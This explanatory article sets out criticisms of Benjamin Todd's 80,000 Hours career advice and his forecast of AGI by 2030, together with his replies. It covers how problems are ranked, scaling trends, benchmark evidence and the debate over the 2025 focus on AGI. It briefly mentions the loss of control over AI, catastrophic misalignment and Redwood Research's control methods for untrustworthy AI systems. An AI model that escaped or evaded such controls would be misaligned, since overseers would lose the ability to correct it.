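# Criticisms of Benjamin Todd's career advice and AGI arguments, and his replies

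## Todd's career advice and his case for AGI by 2030

Benjamin Todd is a British writer and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want their careers to do as much good as possible. It is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. The organisation grew up within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and it now ranks the risks of artificial intelligence first among the problems it lists. Since 2025 Todd has also argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, could well arrive by 2030. Both the advice and the forecast have drawn criticism, some of it aimed at Todd and some at anyone who expects AGI soon.

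Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, according to Cliffipedia's *Benjamin Todd*, and Todd was its chief executive for the first ten years. He became President in May 2022. In the announcement (80,000 Hours, 2022), he said that he had grown less excited about overseeing operations and that his new post would carry no "set responsibilities". He hoped to write, help with outreach and advise on strategy. Howie Lempel took over as chief executive. 80,000 Hours (2024) named Niel Bowerman chief executive in January 2024, after asking Todd and others for their views on the choice. Bowerman still holds the job, and 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* page lists Todd under its founders, separately from the primary staff.

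Todd wrote the career guide and more than 100 articles while he ran 80,000 Hours, so much of the advice began as his. Others have run the organisation since 2022, and it publishes the current rankings of problems under its own name. Todd writes the AGI articles under his name and in the first person, including those hosted by 80,000 Hours. He says in his biography that he also consults for Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, and for a hedge fund that focuses on AI. He says 80,000 Hours reaches 4 million people a year and that over 3,000 people have switched to more impactful careers. Penguin published his book, also titled *80,000 Hours*, in May 2026.

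### How the advice ranks problems

The advice starts from the claim that one more person can achieve far more on some problems than on others. *Want to do good?*, a chapter of the 80,000 Hours career guide, has readers ask how big, neglected and solvable a problem is. Effective altruists often call these factors importance, neglectedness and tractability. The framework comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which the guide lists as 80,000 Hours' largest donor.

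A more exact version, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turns the factors into quantities that multiply together:

```
good done per extra person =
    (good done / share of problem solved)            scale
  × (share of problem solved / % more resources)     solvability
  × (% more resources / extra person)                neglectedness
```

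The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good that one extra person does. Neglectedness matters because one recruit adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.001% to a field of 100,000. 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress, and one person contributes a much larger share of a doubling in a field where few others work.

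80,000 Hours scores these quantities on a logarithmic scale because they differ so widely. Two extra points mean ten times the impact, and it adds the scores together. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on ending factory farming, a gap of more than a thousandfold, or over six points. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two totals differ by four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. It also discounts the largest gaps, because the raw scores make some problems 10,000 times more effective to work on than others and it does not believe the real differences are that large.

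AI ranks high mostly because of how 80,000 Hours measures scale. The organisation takes a longtermist view, on which effects on future generations matter most, though readers may substitute their own values. In its rubric, cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1% scores 12 points, the same as curing cancer, and cutting it by 10% scores 16, the maximum. A technology that might kill or permanently disempower humanity therefore scores very high on scale even if the chance is modest. AI also scores well on neglectedness. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them in check).

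Todd recalls in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that 80,000 Hours first focused on global health, and that it recommended work on pandemics before COVID-19 and on AI risk before ChatGPT. By 2016 its scoring put AI risk first, as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. In 2025, the year it adopted a new strategy centred on AGI, it merged its separate problem categories into a more unified ranking, as its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains. By September 2026 the core problems on its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* page ran from loss of control over AI, through extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics, down to global health and climate change.

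80,000 Hours accepts in its guide that for some readers a less pressing problem will be the better choice. It gives up to four points for personal fit, meaning how likely someone is to excel in a field given their skills, connections and motivation. Four points represent a hundredfold difference. The organisation starts to trust its ranking of two problems when their scores differ by that much, so an exceptional fit can cancel a clear difference between them. Todd warns against judging fit by present interests. He gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student at Oxford who tried evidence-based policy, moved into AI policy and came to find it absorbing.

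### The four drivers

Todd published *The case for AGI by 2030* in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026 as *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. The revision uses a more demanding definition of AGI. The spoken version of 2025 defined it roughly as systems that match humans at almost all knowledge work, while the revision requires systems that do better than humans. Todd puts little weight on the label in either version. He cares about whether AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research.

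Todd's argument draws on growth in both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and for the largest models it has grown more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in effective compute, about twelvefold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow roughly 250,000-fold in the five years from 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That is close to Todd's own figure of 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028, which he says would match the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

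The oldest of his four drivers is larger pretraining runs. In pretraining, developers feed text into a network with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), compare the network's prediction of missing text with the real text, and adjust the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. They repeat this over trillions of pieces of data. More compute allows more parameters and more data, and performance has risen steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Todd concedes in the revision that the growth of pretraining runs has slowed somewhat. He attributes this to developers finding better uses for the compute, and he points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model well ahead of trend, as a sign that larger pretraining runs still improve performance.

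One of those better uses is *reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers*. Developers have the model write out its reasoning on a maths puzzle or coding task, then adjust its parameters to favour reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Todd illustrates the effect with GPQA Diamond, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI models). Specialists with PhDs can mostly answer its science questions, but other people cannot, even with half an hour on Google. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1, made by applying this training to an existing model, reached 70%, about level with the specialists.

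The method also produces its own data, because developers can train the next model on the solutions that pass the check. That model can then solve harder problems. Todd thinks this largely removes the worry that good training text will run out. He expects the gains to be greatest on verifiable tasks, which have a quick and clear check, and to spread at least a little to fields such as law, business strategy and writing. But this training can no longer grow faster than total training compute, because it now takes up the majority of that compute, up from a tiny fraction in 2024.

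The third driver is *longer thinking time*. A model "thinks" by generating text before it answers, and early models drifted off topic or accumulated mistakes after the equivalent of about a minute. Todd estimates that o1 could use about an hour, and that the AI systems that solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics used the equivalent of a thousand years. By paying for longer thinking, buyers can get results that would otherwise be a model generation away. Developers can also train a new model to give the same answers more quickly, let the new model think for longer, and repeat. DeepMind used essentially this loop to make its AlphaZero program superhuman at Go.

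The last item on the list is *software that lets models act as agents*. Developers give a reasoning model memory and tools, known as "scaffolding", so that it can plan, act, record the result and revise the plan until it reaches a goal. Reliability matters most here because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. Todd uses this arithmetic to explain why agents can seem useless for a long while and then become useful within months.

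He does not assume that these four drivers will be enough, and he expects at least one more by 2030. He observes that new ones have appeared every year or two, as researchers look for the next when returns to the last begin to fade.

### From the drivers to 2030

Todd's argument has three steps. The first is that all four drivers will continue until at least 2028. Companies are already building data centres large enough for the training runs he projects, and a run on the scale he expects for 2028 would cost around $10 billion, compared with over $100 billion in annual revenue from frontier AI. He thinks rapid progress for at least two more years should be the default expectation, barring an agreement to slow down or a serious economic shock.

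He then extrapolates, mainly from models' time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The research group METR tracks it on tasks in coding, cybersecurity and AI research. Models could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability in September 2026, and if growth since 2024 continues, they will reach month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. He uses revenue as a rough cross-check. If it triples every year from $100 billion, it will reach about $8 trillion in four years, near the $10 trillion he associates with a system that can do most remote work.

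Systems with month-long horizons might not count as AGI, but Todd argues that they could be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer and that companies could run millions of copies. If those copies improved the algorithms, the next copies would be better, and he thinks three to five years of progress could then happen in less than one. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on whether doubling research effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency. In a May 2026 interview on 80,000 Hours' podcast, Todd estimated that the research workforce grows 30% to 40% a year while efficiency triples. On those figures, efficiency has doubled between three and just over four times for each doubling of the workforce.

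The last step in Todd's argument is that compute and research staff cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, because money, chips, electricity and talent will all run short. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. Todd reasons that a breakthrough is most likely while compute and staff are growing fastest, so the chance of AGI is highest in the next few years and falls afterwards. He argues that either AI becomes able to fund and carry out its own further development sometime between 2028 and 2032, or progress slows. He gives rough probabilities for a fast, a medium and a long scenario, and AGI arrives by 2030 only in the fast one.

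### What a short timeline does to career choice

Todd combined his career advice with his case for AGI by 2030 in a 2025 primer, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. The primer follows his older framework. He argues that AGI might be the most transformative issue of the age, that only a few thousand people work full time on its risks, and that hundreds of jobs, most of them not technical, are open to those who want to help. His timeline (a forecast of when AGI will arrive) adds urgency, because AGI could soon make many other ways of doing good obsolete. 80,000 Hours makes the same connection in the introduction to its problem list, which appears in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026). The organization says AI had been a top issue since 2016 and that the possibility of AGI by 2030 made it more urgent.

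A shorter timeline also lowers the value of preparation. Todd suggests that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile, given that the period in which work on AI matters most might last from 4 to 15 years. If it lasts 15 years, someone who spends the first year training does the equivalent of 18.2 years of work in the remaining 14. If it lasts only 4, they do the equivalent of 3.9 years of work, slightly less than if they had started immediately.

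Todd applied the same reasoning to his own career. Around 2016, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, 80,000 Hours told readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd went on building effective altruism instead, partly because a community of people who want to do good can switch to whichever problem is later most pressing. That flexibility is less useful when there is little time to use it. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that the case for working directly on AI gets "stronger and stronger" as timelines shorten, and that he had acted on it for the last few years.

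Todd does not tell everyone to plan around a three-year timeline. A student who will not graduate before 2029 can do little in the fast scenario, while someone with ten years of government experience might have 10 or 100 times a new graduate's influence in a slower one. A person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage of each contribution falls, so Todd suggests aiming for the point where the two curves cross, a little later than the shortest timeline. As a rule of thumb, he says in the primer that people under 24 should lean towards building skills and connections, people over 30 should mostly use their existing skills right away, and those in between could do either. He also accepts that some people may support the work in their spare time or choose a different problem.

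## Is the career advice elitist and too focused on AI?

Both complaints are about how 80,000 Hours allocates its small staff's time. It puts that time where it expects the most impact, so it focused first on a narrow group of people and then, from 2025, on a single problem, AI. Critics objected to the narrow audience first.

### Whom the advice leaves out

80,000 Hours published some of the sharpest criticism on its own website. For *Anonymous contributors answer* (February 2020), staff asked people whose work they respected to name the organisation's biggest flaws. One contributor knew capable people who donated a lot and joined in debates within effective altruism, yet believed the advice was for people "vastly more impressive than they are". Another thought the site was poorly designed for people from poor backgrounds. Someone else complained of a belief that effective altruists had only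 about ten legitimate careers to choose from, when dozens could make a huge difference.

Not every contributor wanted a broader audience. One proposed hiring ten full-time organisers to cover the most influential American campuses, so that future politicians and philanthropists would encounter the ideas early. The complaint about demoralised readers was that the public website left many of them thinking they had nothing to contribute, and it came with the concession that 80,000 Hours could reasonably court an elite in private. That concession makes the objection hard to dismiss, because it allows that helping a few exceptional people might do the most good.

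Some job applicants objected to what 80,000 Hours had written about "talent gaps" at effective altruist organisations, which some readers took to mean that a capable person could get hired there fairly easily. One commenter said that many of these organisations made offers to fewer than 5% of applicants. Todd tried to correct the impression by using the term "skill bottlenecks" instead. An employer can be short of one particular skill and still turn away many talented people who lack it.

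An earlier critic, a programmer with a mathematics degree from Cambridge, pointed out that most people who aim for such competitive jobs will end up in their backup plan. The site's planning tool offered little help with that. Its examples of a last resort included moving back in with parents, working at a deli and living off savings on a friend's sofa, but many people have no parents or savings to fall back on. 80,000 Hours replied that it deeply regretted demoralising anyone, but that it also heard from readers the advice had motivated, and the overall effect was hard to know. It had decided to supply the scarcest skills needed for its top problems instead of advising graduates in general, partly because a few large career changes are easier to track than many small ones.

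The same discussion showed how much the elitism charge depends on the ranking of problems. One reader said the site made people feel like failures for earning "only" $200,000 and giving away $60,000 a year. When another asked how 80,000 Hours would score such a donor, Todd answered that the donor's plan change would be among its top 150 ever, with a rating of 10, provided that 80,000 Hours was mainly responsible and the money went to a fund for the long-term future. For other causes he referred the reader to a survey of the movement's leaders, whose median answers made that fund about 32 times as cost-effective as the global health fund. The reader worked out that the same $60,000 given to global health would probably count as a single plan change, although the donor's ability and sacrifice would be the same.

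A writer who was about to join the staff of 80,000 Hours partly defended the advice, arguing that readers should use it to find the best career open to them, not as a ranking of everyone's careers. But the writer conceded that 80,000 Hours was more likely to recommend jobs that effective altruists already knew about, and that it sometimes left out a career only because nobody had looked into it.

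Final-year students at an American high school raised different objections to one of Todd's essays on career planning. Their economics teacher, who had six years' experience of effective altruism, had assigned it as reading. The students said the approach would cause burnout, and that it suited people-pleasers, or only people who wanted huge responsibilities. They also said it ignored the value of normal careers such as shipping logistics and would stop working if everyone followed it. The essay answers some of these objections, since Todd counts personal priorities among the aims of a career. One student answered the objection about everyone following the advice by pointing to diminishing returns. The essay didn't answer the point about shipping logistics, so the teacher explained that many effective altruists do value excellent work in ordinary jobs. The students had stopped objecting by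 the next day, though a reader of the teacher's account wondered whether they had simply found it easier to agree. One class is weak evidence either way, but the logistics objection is similar to a point in the 2020 criticisms, where a contributor wanted the movement to value police officers and flight attendants who donate and think about its ideas in their spare time.

Todd was open about the intended audience. In 2020 he wrote that at least half of 80,000 Hours' effort went on English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5% chance or better of entering a priority path, a type of career it had singled out as among the most valuable. He listed the people it served badly:

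- people over 35, and especially over 40
- people under 20
- people who wanted advice in another language or for countries outside the English-speaking world
- people who wanted to donate or do part-time advocacy without changing jobs
- people focused on global health or factory farming
- people whose best career change lay outside the priority paths.

Even inside the target group, advisers could speak to only about a fifth of those who applied.

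He denied that this meant serving only graduates of the best universities. He said that some junior government jobs counted as AI policy, one of the priority paths, and that a survey had found that about half the staff of effective altruist organisations had not attended one of the world's top 20 universities. But that figure also supports the criticism, because it implies that about half had attended one, and those universities educate a tiny share of the world's graduates.

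A former community organiser told Todd that this approach had damaged trust, because newcomers expected general advice and found that 80,000 Hours favoured particular causes. The organiser argued that careers advisers could be impartial, just as civil servants advise ministers impartially despite holding political views. Todd replied that broader advice would shift effort to areas with far lower expected impact. He also thought it more honest to publish a ranking than to promote causes the staff did not believe in. 80,000 Hours had about 14 staff for six priority areas, so he preferred to leave careers advice on global poverty to people who prioritise it. He conceded that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented itself as a more general service than it was, and he hoped it would broaden over time.

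Another commenter replied to Todd that the goals themselves seemed to have changed. The career guide had once seemed meant to help readers think systematically about any cause, but by 2018 the aim seemed to be "to recruit readers to work in AI and ops", meaning the management and administration of organisations. Todd's point about honesty justifies publishing a ranking, but only the shortage of staff explains why people who reject the ranking get so little help. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, Todd did say he would like the organisation's users to pursue a portfolio of approaches, but he meant variety among longtermists, who already share the view behind the ranking.

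### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

In March 2025, nearly three years after Todd stepped down as chief executive, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus further. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* commits staff to put their proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. They would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and readers should expect no new articles on such topics for the foreseeable future. Existing articles and podcasts would stay online, perhaps less prominently, and the job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them. The new focus still included work on pandemics or nuclear weapons where AI made those risks worse.

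The staff gave three main reasons. AGI might arrive much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier. There was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were set. And 80,000 Hours had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, so it wanted to do that first. It kept its promise about old material and still listed factory farming among its core problems in September 2026.

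The replies to critics of this decision came from staff, not from Todd.

One objection was that the movement had *lost its broadest entry point*. 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building its search rankings and its readers' trust, and a critic doubted that smaller groups could replace it in the short term. The critic wanted it to start a separate organisation for AGI and keep at least a lean version of the old one. A student said they had been heading for clinical medicine when they came across the old site's list of problems, and had moved into biosecurity as a result. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one. But they said the existing site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was, and they did not want to put their limited time into a service that did not reflect their views.

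Critics also expected *harm to other causes*, and 80,000 Hours agreed that these would become more neglected. It hoped that others would fill the gap, naming Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, two smaller careers organisations. Its own method of ranking problems implies that each extra person does more good in a more neglected cause, but that is little comfort if fewer people hear about the cause.

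The complaint about consultation was weaker. An AI safety researcher found the focus on AGI defensible but thought it odd that one organisation's staff should make a decision that would reshape the whole movement, and suspected that most effective altruists did not share the staff's view. The student wanted advance notice so that other organisations could prepare. Another reader saw little use in notice and thought an independent organisation should do what it judged best. One commenter preferred the blunt announcement, saying that the movement's institutions had favoured AI for years and young people could now see this. The organisation had no obvious duty to hold a vote, but a few months' warning would have had few drawbacks and would have given the alternatives time to expand.

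*The soul of EA is in trouble* argues that comparing causes is the core of effective altruism, and accuses 80,000 Hours of "effectively saying the analysis is done". More broadly, it warns that people who seek influence over AI in order to do good may lose sight of that goal. Its author had met people who had completed a well-known AI safety course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk.

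Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' web programme, replied that every strategy needs some intermediate goal as a proxy for doing good. That goal used to be career changes in general, and was now helping AGI go well. As evidence that the analysis continued, she said chief executive Niel Bowerman had recently spent several weeks on which AI problems most needed people, comparing coups that use AI, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment. Her critic was not persuaded, and worried that if even 80,000 Hours led with the conclusion, nobody would be left to teach people how to compare causes.

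Koehler's example concerns choices within AI, so it does not show that 80,000 Hours still tests AI against other causes. The 2025 revision of its problem ranking is better evidence of that. Koehler also takes the worry about process seriously. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025), she argued that her team should keep teaching effective altruism's ideas and habits of thought, because people do not yet have robust answers about what will help with AI and so need to keep questioning their plans.

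### Are there enough jobs, and should they be at AI companies?

If 80,000 Hours sends more people towards one field, that field needs enough jobs for them. In 2020, one of the contributors already worried about encouraging people to pursue jobs that did not exist.

Todd sees a shortage of people working on AI risk. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he estimated that 1,000 or 2,000 people work full time on the risk of losing control of AI, while perhaps 100,000 to a million work on making it more capable. METR, the group that measures time horizons, had about 20 useful projects in mind but only enough engineers for two or three.

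This shows that there is plenty of useful work, but not that most people who retrain will find a job. Many applicants may lack the scarce skills, and an organisation can hire only as fast as its managers and budget allow. By Todd's own figures, competition could be stiff. If one in a thousand of the 4 million people whom 80,000 Hours reaches each year applied, there would be 4,000 applicants for the hundreds of open jobs he spoke of in 2025. It would be useful to know what share of career changers have found relevant work a year or two later, but Todd's evidence comes almost entirely from the employers' side.

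Some of the available jobs are at the companies that build frontier AI, and people disagree about whether taking one does good at all. Todd's answer in the interview was "it's complicated". These companies have some of the strongest teams for research on aligning and controlling AI, and they can use the results in their products. But they also speed up the technology that creates the risk. Outside groups can do valuable research too. Todd gave the example of Redwood Research, which helped pioneer methods for controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy.

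Todd traces much of the disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who expect one, and who see little hope in alignment research, tend to think that only an indefinite pause would help, so joining an AI company is useless or worse. People who think humanity will probably get through, and that nobody can stop development anyway, are more inclined to join one and try to improve the odds from inside. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, raised the further objection that safety research can accelerate AI. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them safer but also much more useful, which drew more money into the field. Todd accepted that this happens, but he still preferred fast AI progress with a strong safety community to equally fast progress without one, and he wanted other people to build support for a temporary pause.

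Todd's advice about working at AI companies comes with warnings. He said people are biased towards concluding that a famous employer that pays well is also the most ethical choice, and that they should have a concrete plan for what they will do there. They could write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and ask friends to hold them to it. He said most people who disagree with a company's mission last only a couple of years, and pointed to the safety-minded staff who had left OpenAI. 80,000 Hours also said in its 2025 announcement that someone working at an AI company could do a lot of accidental harm, and neither it nor Todd assumes a job is safe just because its title includes the word "safety".

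### Todd's answers in 2026

On 80,000 Hours' podcast with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), Todd rejected the idea that only technical researchers can help with AI. Organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours often reported their worst shortages in operations, such as management, hiring and accounting. They also needed people in communications and in government. Todd thought that someone without a background in AI could move into such work within a couple of months. People who stay in their jobs could donate, correct misconceptions about AI or build political support for a pause.

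This makes room for more kinds of worker, which largely answers the complaint about ten legitimate careers. One of the anonymous contributors had urged 80,000 Hours to start with a cause and ask what it needed, and suggested managers, communicators and people in government. Todd now gives almost the same list. It is a weaker answer for someone who rejects the cause. Todd told Qureshi that even people who want to work on global health should think hard about how AI could help or affect it, and 80,000 Hours now produces new material on fewer kinds of problem.

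The book covers more than AI, which is one reason 80,000 Hours went ahead with it after changing strategy. The staff hoped it would teach readers to think about the impact of their careers, whatever they went on to do. The Hoover Institution's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, includes among its heroes David Nalin, whose treatment for dehydration has saved millions of children. Penguin, however, sells the book as a guide to an "AI-proof" career. This appeals to readers' self-interest and may attract people who would never have opened a book about effective altruism.

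Todd told Labenz that everyone should plan over at least five or ten years, because the years of greatest influence may continue well after AGI arrives, so his advice does not depend on a single date for AGI. He therefore still recommends a year of retraining, even if it raises productivity by only 20%. He said that gain would take roughly four or five years to make up for the lost year. Counting the training year, the break-even point is six years, so the advice holds for most of his five-to-ten-year range but falls slightly short at five years.

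### If AGI comes later

80,000 Hours has moved its AGI forecast back but kept its strategy. In its original announcement, it described AGI by 2030 as plausible. Staff changed this to "within the next decade" in early 2026. They now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period a probability above 50%.

That fits part of their case. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, long before it expected AGI so soon, and a threat to humanity's survival would be just as serious if it arrived in 2035. The case also doesn't require AGI to be likely. One reader, commenting on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, agreed that effective altruists overestimate how close AGI is, but argued that a 10% chance of the current approach leading to AGI would more than justify their efforts.

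Those arguments support ranking AI first, but they give weaker support for giving up new work on almost everything else, which is what most critics of the change objected to. If AGI takes longer to arrive, there may be more time to influence laws and norms, and the field can grow, so each new recruit adds a smaller share. Todd also came to value the flexibility of a broad community less as his timelines shortened, so by his own reasoning, a broad entry point regains some of its value if they lengthen again.

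One commenter asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its wider focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models had not passed a chosen benchmark by 2030. The staff had said in the announcement they would identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but they gave no figures and set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. The commitment would matter most in Todd's third scenario, in which progress stalls until researchers find a new approach or the economy grows enough to pay for more computing power. Todd told Labenz that this scenario looks increasingly unlikely and that he would not make it his main bet.

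## Do benchmark trends show that AGI is near?

Todd bases much of his forecast on METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. At 50% reliability, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person a few seconds, and GPT-4 could do tasks that take a few minutes. In his revised article for 80,000 Hours, Todd reports that the time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. His forecast extends the faster trend.

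### From three hours to a month

Todd starts from a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the calculation runs:

```
167 hours / 3 hours ≈ 56 times longer
log2(56) ≈ 5.8 doublings
5.8 doublings × 4 months ≈ 23 months, i.e. August 2028
```

On the same trend, the horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) in late 2029. These dates are sensitive to the doubling time and the success rate. At the older doubling time of seven months, month-long tasks would not arrive until early 2030. At a 50% success rate, the horizon had passed 16 hours by September 2026, which would put month-long tasks in late 2027.

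The three-hour starting point is uncertain. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says models had already reached three hours in April. With a doubling every four months, they should have reached about seven hours by September. Either progress at 80% reliability slowed over the summer or the September figure was out of date. METR has struggled to write hard tasks fast enough, and it acknowledged in January, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that its updated set had few tasks the newest models could not do.

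*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, but in October 2026 Todd reported no slowdown, and a doubling every four months is still eightfold growth a year.

### Company hype and expert opinion

Todd opened the March 2025 version of his article with confident statements about AGI from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several readers thought this was a weak start, because these executives need investors to believe them. One said that nobody takes crypto executives very seriously on the future of crypto. Another recalled that Elon Musk had promised almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. This reader suspected Anthropic's Dario Amodei of doing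 the same with AGI, since he had said "two to three years" in 2023 and again in 2025.

A third commenter replied that Amodei's 2023 statement was about a system that could talk for an hour like a well-educated person, while his 2025 statement was about one that could do serious intellectual work such as original research. Someone else agreed that the two statements were not obviously inconsistent, but thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic. Todd said that his article examined the companies' claims and did not depend on them. Another reader thought the companies' revenue forecasts looked modest for firms on the verge of AGI, citing Anthropic's forecast of $34.5 billion for 2027. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, already well above that forecast.

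In his October 2026 review, Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. But eighteen months is three times the forecast, and if longer forecasts slipped by the same factor, "three years away" could mean nine. Todd also has a financial stake in short timelines. When a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against them, he replied that his investments already exposed him heavily to them. These investments suggest that he believes his forecast, but they also give him a reason to want others to believe it.

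Readers also accused Todd of quoting executives who agreed with him and discounting surveys that gave later dates. In one survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating all jobs by 2116. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting political events) gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. Todd answered that the superforecasters made their estimate in 2022, before ChatGPT. He added that the researchers also gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task better than humans by 2032, which he found hard to reconcile with the 2116 date unless they had not thought about it carefully.

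Todd now has good reason to discount the slowest forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. It did so in September 2026. But one bad forecast about maths does not show that the same researchers are wrong about jobs, or that the most optimistic group is right.

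Todd does not claim that benchmark trends show AGI is near. He argues that no group of experts is reliable enough to defer to, and that AGI by 2030 falls within the range of expert opinion. If 30% of experts thought a plane would explode, he says, nobody should conclude that it definitely wouldn't. The analogy is a good argument for precautions, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether AGI is more likely to arrive around 2030 or 2055. Todd calls a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil, published by Epoch AI, probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. Erdil argued that AGI was several decades away, though he still expected AI to transform society. Todd comments that 30 years is not long in the scheme of history. That is fair, but a 30-year timeline would remove most of the urgency from his advice to someone choosing a career.

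### Memorised answers and slow learners

Todd's reasons for doubt in 2025 included contamination, which is when a model scores well on a test because its training data contained the questions or close copies of them. One reader raised a case where contamination was very unlikely, because researchers gave several leading models the 2025 USA Math Olympiad problems hours after the contest. None scored above 5%. OpenAI had recently reported that its o3 model scored 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard maths problems. Todd pointed out that the researchers had tested o3-mini, a weaker model that scored about 10% on FrontierMath, and that they had graded whole proofs, whereas FrontierMath checks final answers.

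He now has a better reply. Epoch AI has a newer collection of 50 previously unsolved research problems, and AI had solved six of them by September 2026. Training data can't contain an answer that nobody has found, so contamination can't explain progress in maths, though it may still explain progress on some other benchmarks.

Yarrow Bouchard wrote several posts in 2025 against short AGI timelines in general, not against Todd in particular. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (Yarrow, 2025) relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve. Leading models then scored under 5%, and several scored zero. Readers replied that models had basically solved the first version of the test and might soon solve the second. By October 2025 Bouchard gave the best score as under 30%, and models have since scored far higher. Bouchard had said in the comments that a high score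 would show some progress towards AGI but could not show that AGI had arrived. By that standard, the new scores are modest evidence for short timelines.

Bouchard's objections to the design of benchmarks have held up better. Bouchard (2025) argued in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that software has to grade most of these tests, which rules out much of what people do at work. Developers also pay large workforces to write training examples that patch a model's known weaknesses, so a better score may reflect many small fixes instead of greater general intelligence.

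The most developed of the posts, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, is about how slowly AI learns. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the strategy game StarCraft II against itself to reach the top league. Bouchard generously assumed that a professional player needs 23 years of playing time, equal to 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. On that assumption, humans learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Top players also suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few people at its level met it repeatedly and learned its habits, while it could not learn theirs. Bouchard concluded that a skill tested on a "frozen" benchmark is not the same as a human skill, which includes adapting when circumstances change. Many jobs, such as psychotherapy, also have few recordings for AI to learn from.

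Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000, partly because no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. The maths results have since made that claim out of date and removed much of the basis for such confidence. The point about adaptation still holds, and Todd himself lists the inability to learn from small amounts of data, or to keep learning after training, among the biggest weaknesses of current systems. He expects researchers to find ways round it by 2030, as they have with earlier obstacles, but this forecast depends on a future discovery rather than on a trend continuing.

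One of Bouchard's readers offered a different answer, that AI need not learn the way people do, just as planes do not flap their wings. An AI that is far faster and cheaper than a person, the reader argued, can make up for learning badly by trying thousands of approaches where a person tries one. This works well when someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded.

### Long, ill-defined work

Todd thinks the strongest argument against rapid progress is that AI may struggle with work that is hard to evaluate. On this view, AI will become superhuman at clearly defined tasks, including much of maths and coding. But success at deciding what to build, or at running a project for a year, cannot be checked quickly and clearly, so developers cannot easily use reinforcement learning to train models for such work. The training data also contains few examples of it. If most professional jobs consist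 largely of such work, AI will remain a tool and people will remain the bottleneck.

Todd illustrates this with a software engineer who spends half of each week coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of the time:

```
output = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 times
```

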